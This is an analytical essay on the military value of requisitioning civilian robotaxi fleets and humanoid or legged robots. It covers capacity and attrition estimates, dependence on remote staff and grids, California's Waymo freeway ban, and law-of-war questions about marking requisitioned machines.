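Suppose an army takes over the 1,200 or so Waymo cars in San Francisco and uses them to move supplies between a port, warehouses and hospitals in the mapped area. It is doubtful whether American law would allow this outside a declared war. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Using Bloomberg's figure of 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is about 170 miles per car per day. At that rate, a car could make eight round trips a day to a place ten miles away.

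The other inputs are assumptions that four-fifths of the cars are available on a given day and that each carries 300 kg, about the weight of four adults.

| | Inside the mapped city | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The car's software | Soldiers |
| Cars | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share available | 80% | 50% |
| Payload | 0.3 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| Distance each way | 10 miles | 40 miles |
| Round trips a day | 8 | 2 |
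| Daily lift | 2,304 tonnes | 360 tonnes |
| Ten-tonne trucks needed for the same work | 36 | 23 |

The truck figures assume that 80% of the trucks are available and make the same number of trips. Inside the city, the whole taxi fleet would replace only 36 trucks and their drivers. Pallets do not fit in a taxi, so people would have to load and unload the cars by hand. If the load came in 15 kg boxes and one person could move 120 an hour, this would take about 320 people on eight-hour shifts. About 20 forklift drivers could handle the same weight on pallets.

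Outside the mapped area, the cars cannot drive themselves, and fewer are ready for use at any time because they are far from their chargers and spare parts. Soldiers can drive Waymo's present models, but it would take 600 soldiers to move what 23 truck drivers could. Cars built without a steering wheel, like Zoox's, could not be driven.

The fleet would be better at moving people. Inside the city, the same 960 available cars could carry about 30,000 passengers a day, the same number as 96 buses with 50 seats each. The cars could also pick people up at their doors, which would help in evacuating a hospital or bringing in reservists.

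Small vehicles have one advantage over trucks in a war. An enemy has to hit 33 taxis to destroy as much cargo as one ten-tonne truck carries. If each hit takes one FPV drone at Ukraine's average price of a little under $600, the enemy would spend about $20,000 instead of $600. But a driverless taxi costs far more than the drone, so the defender would still lose more money than the enemy with each hit.

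Driverless trucks would be worth more to an army than taxis. One heavy truck with a 30-tonne load carries the same weight as 100 of the taxis in this example, and port workers can load it with ordinary equipment. Pony AI says its fourth-generation truck is in mass production and that the company is preparing regular commercial service in Jiangmen and at the Mawan port in Shenzhen.

### How long the fleet would last

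If a fleet loses a constant share r of its vehicles each day and gets no replacements, the number left after t days is:

N(t) = N0(1 − r)^t

N0 is the number at the start. No loss rate has been published for driverless cars in a war, so the nearest evidence comes from small drones. In RUSI's early averages from Ukraine, a quadcopter lasted three flights and a fixed-wing drone six. If the risk is constant, a third of the quadcopters and a sixth of the fixed-wing drones are lost on each flight. The table applies these rates to 1,200 cars that each make one trip a day near the front, and uses an assumed rate of 1% for work further back.

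| Loss rate a day | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 30 days | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 356 | 70 | 0 | 1.7 days |
| One-sixth | 694 | 335 | 5 | 3.8 days |
| 1% | 1,164 | 1,118 | 888 | 69 days |

At the highest loss rate, the fleet would make about 3,600 trips before the last car was gone, carrying at most 1,080 tonnes of supplies, or 108 truckloads, some of which would be lost with the cars. The comparison with drones is rough, because a car has to keep to roads, which makes it easier to find, but does not fall out of the air when it loses its radio link. A commander would also presumably stop sending the cars after losing a third of them in a day.

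Replacing lost vehicles makes much difference only when the loss rate is low. If an army receives R new vehicles a day and loses a fraction r of its fleet each day, the fleet settles at about R/r vehicles, whatever its starting size. Waymo plans to grow from 8,000 to 20,000 cars during 2027, or by about 33 a day. If the army received all of those new cars, it could sustain a fleet of about 3,300 at a daily loss rate of 1%, but only about 100 at a rate of one-third. Waymo gets many of its cars from Zeekr in China, so a war with China could stop the supply.

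### What the cars depend on

An army that used the fleet would have to keep several civilian systems running.

- Maps. In September 2026 WeRide and its partners obtained a Spanish licence for driverless cars, and they then started mapping the Madrid area before offering any service. Expansion can look very fast. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion that took place within a week. But that was the week in which Waymo opened the areas to riders, after earlier preparation on intact streets.
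- Depots. Staff clean the sensors, repair the cars and park them between shifts. A fleet concentrated in a few depots is an easy target.
- Charging. At about 3 miles per kilowatt-hour, 1,200 electric cars driving 170 miles a day need an average of nearly 3 megawatts. A city grid can supply that easily. Without the grid, it would take almost 50 of the 60-kilowatt generators that armies use in the field, running day and night.
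- Remote staff. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. An average car would therefore need help almost daily.
- Mobile networks. A remote worker once told a Waymo car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*.

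Some of the remote staff work in the Philippines. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies remote supervision, told Axios that having them closer would help. An army that relied on these staff could not compel those in Manila to keep working.

Remote staff can also become a bottleneck when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that a queue built up because so many requests arrived at once. In California, a request normally comes about every 50 seconds. If damage to streets and signals raised the rate tenfold, one would arrive about every five seconds.

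An attack on a city would probably cut power and mobile service together, so the cars would need the most help when the staff were hardest to reach. The vendor could also withdraw the fleet's software support.

### The freeway ban in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. One officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

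The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering construction zones, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May, and its June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides at the end of July, and the problem came back within about three months of a fix. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other markets that had them.

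Waymo says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, and its cars still run on Californian city streets. The ban is not evidence that the cars are unable to drive on freeways most of the time, and an army at war might accept a risk that a state regulator would not.

The incidents are still bad news for military use, because roads near a war are full of closures, with engineers filling craters and military police redirecting vehicles. A car that tried to drive around a military checkpoint could easily be shot at. An army would need much the same proof that Waymo has to provide before its cars can return to freeways. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency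 scenes and other complex conditions.

Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, draws a similar conclusion in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* from the data that companies use to train the cars. Steckler notes that Waymo's latest dataset contains more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Nothing comparable exists for war zones. An enemy would also try to deceive the cars, as both armies in Ukraine already do to surveillance with decoys and smoke. Steckler expects the money and political will of a major war to remove many obstacles, but not all the technical ones.

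### Humanoids at work

The most detailed results come from the makers. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 on an 11-month trial at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding, or about 70 an hour. They worked in one spot, and the parts arrived in the same position each time. The forearm failed more often than any other component.

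Agility Robotics' Digit had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025, about 17 months after the contract began. That averages about 200 a day, which one person could move in a few hours. Still, the work was paid, and the robot did the same repetitive job for more than a year.

In early 2026 a manager at the Chinese maker UBTech told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes. This is probably the most useful estimate, because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's productivity. It suggests that about 260 to 430 robots working 20 hours a day could do the box handling that takes 320 people in the taxi example. Those robots would be a large share of the humanoids now in industrial work, and they would only enable 1,200 taxis to do the job of 36 trucks.

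### Batteries, loads and terrain

Unitree's G1, one of the most widely sold humanoids, weighs about 35 kg, carries 2 to 3 kg in its arms and runs for about two hours. Boston Dynamics' new Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly and 30 kg repeatedly, and works for about four hours before it changes its own battery. An infantry soldier often carries more than 30 kg for a whole day. A robot working away from a depot would need regular deliveries of charged batteries.

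Humanoid robots also have to adjust constantly to stay upright, while a four-legged robot can stand still with little effort. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds that the need to balance makes both walking and handling objects harder for humanoids, particularly on rough ground. The strongest four-legged models carry up to 180 kg.

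Frey and colleagues report that legged robots walk reliably on flat ground and increasingly on rough ground, but cannot assess what they are stepping on, such as whether a stone is loose or a branch will give way. Engineers cannot yet formally prove that a legged robot's control program is safe, which matters when a 90 kg machine works among soldiers. A sense of touch would help a humanoid handle unfamiliar objects, but artificial skin is still too fragile for wide use.

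### Military trials

In February 2026 the American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine. Press reports said they would first support reconnaissance. Foundation designs its robots partly for military customers. Two machines can serve as a demonstration, but they are too few to test how an army could use a fleet. The wheeled and tracked carriers that Ukraine already uses are cheaper and more stable than humanoids, and reaching a trench doesn't require climbing stairs.

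Armies have gone further with four-legged robots. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a brigade training with "robot wolves" of about 70 kg, some armed, and the army displayed them at its parade in Beijing that September. These are military designs, so they are weak evidence of what a civilian robot dog would be worth. The US Air Force has used Ghost Robotics' dogs to patrol Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for several years, and that work is closer to what a civilian model could do.

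### Which uses would come first

Humanoids would probably be most useful in depots, where floors are flat, chargers are nearby and the same kinds of boxes arrive every day. They could work nights and free some soldiers for other jobs. Unloading trucks would be the next most useful job, although mixed boxes stacked in a dark trailer are harder to handle than identical crates on a shelf. Because the robots would stay well behind the front, they would last long enough to be worth requisitioning. Forklifts and conveyor belts would still work better wherever goods come on pallets.

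Guarding suits robot dogs and wheeled robots better than humanoids, since the job is mostly to move around with a camera and raise an alarm. Experience with police robots suggests caution even here. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot, the K5, in the Times Square subway station from 2023. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sophisticated machine with limited usefulness in the field. Zhou and colleagues also interviewed eight police officers in Virginia, who thought ground robots could reduce the strain of searching for missing people. The sample is small, and the officers had not yet used the robots.

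Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier study of disaster drills, in which operators spent much of their time working out what the robot was doing and where it was. If each guard robot needed one person to watch it, the robots would not reduce the number of people needed. To replace many sentries, they would have to patrol and judge alarms largely by themselves.

Carrying ammunition forward or bringing back wounded soldiers would need much more:

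- a battery that lasts a full shift in cold weather, or a safe way to swap it near the front
- reliable walking on mud, rubble and stairs with a load of 30 kg or more
- hands that can cope with objects the robot has not handled before
- enough computing power on board to work without a network
- a price low enough for an army to accept losing the robot

The first four are engineering problems, and progress on them has been quick. The price may fall as production grows, but wheeled carriers will become cheaper too. A humanoid's main advantage is that it fits places built for people, such as ships, tunnels and damaged buildings. Armies would probably want it there first, in small numbers.

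### The robots that stay civilian

When an army takes only part of a fleet, an enemy may suspect every vehicle in it, which would put civilian passengers at risk. Suppose the army takes 300 of the 1,200 taxis in the San Francisco example and does not repaint them. If the cars were spread evenly over the city, three of every four that an enemy drone operator saw would be civilian. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California had a rider aboard for about 52% of their miles. An operator who attacked one of the taxis at random would therefore have about a 39% chance of hitting one with a civilian passenger.

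The law of war requires attackers to presume that a car is civilian when in doubt, and it also places duties on defenders. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires states to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, which is an argument for separate depots and districts. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing enemies while pretending to be civilian. Moving blankets in a car that still has its company logo is unlikely to count as perfidy, but using an armed robot in a delivery company's colours could.

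Marking the requisitioned machines is the obvious remedy. It would protect the civilian cars, but it would also make the military ones easier for the enemy to find, so a commander has a reason to delay it. Painting 300 cars would take a few days, and a government could require the marking as a condition of handing them over. Marking works less well for small drones, because nobody can read a sign on an aircraft 100 metres up. A radio identification signal could distinguish civilian drones, but an army could copy it.

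Ukraine largely avoided the problem in the air by closing its airspace to civilian flights, including most drone flights, in February 2022. That protected bystanders from confusion, but it also grounded the farmers and film-makers who used drones. A city could ban driverless taxis in the same way, but it would lose the civilian service it had kept 900 cars to provide.

In some such attacks, the attacker knows the target is civilian. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, including people in ordinary cars. Painted markings would not have protected those people, because marking helps most against an enemy that is trying to obey the law.

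If armies used humanoids as sentries, a soldier looking through a poor thermal camera might mistake a person for a robot and fire with less hesitation. Makers could also lose sales, because a shop or care home may not want a model that its customers have seen carrying a rifle.
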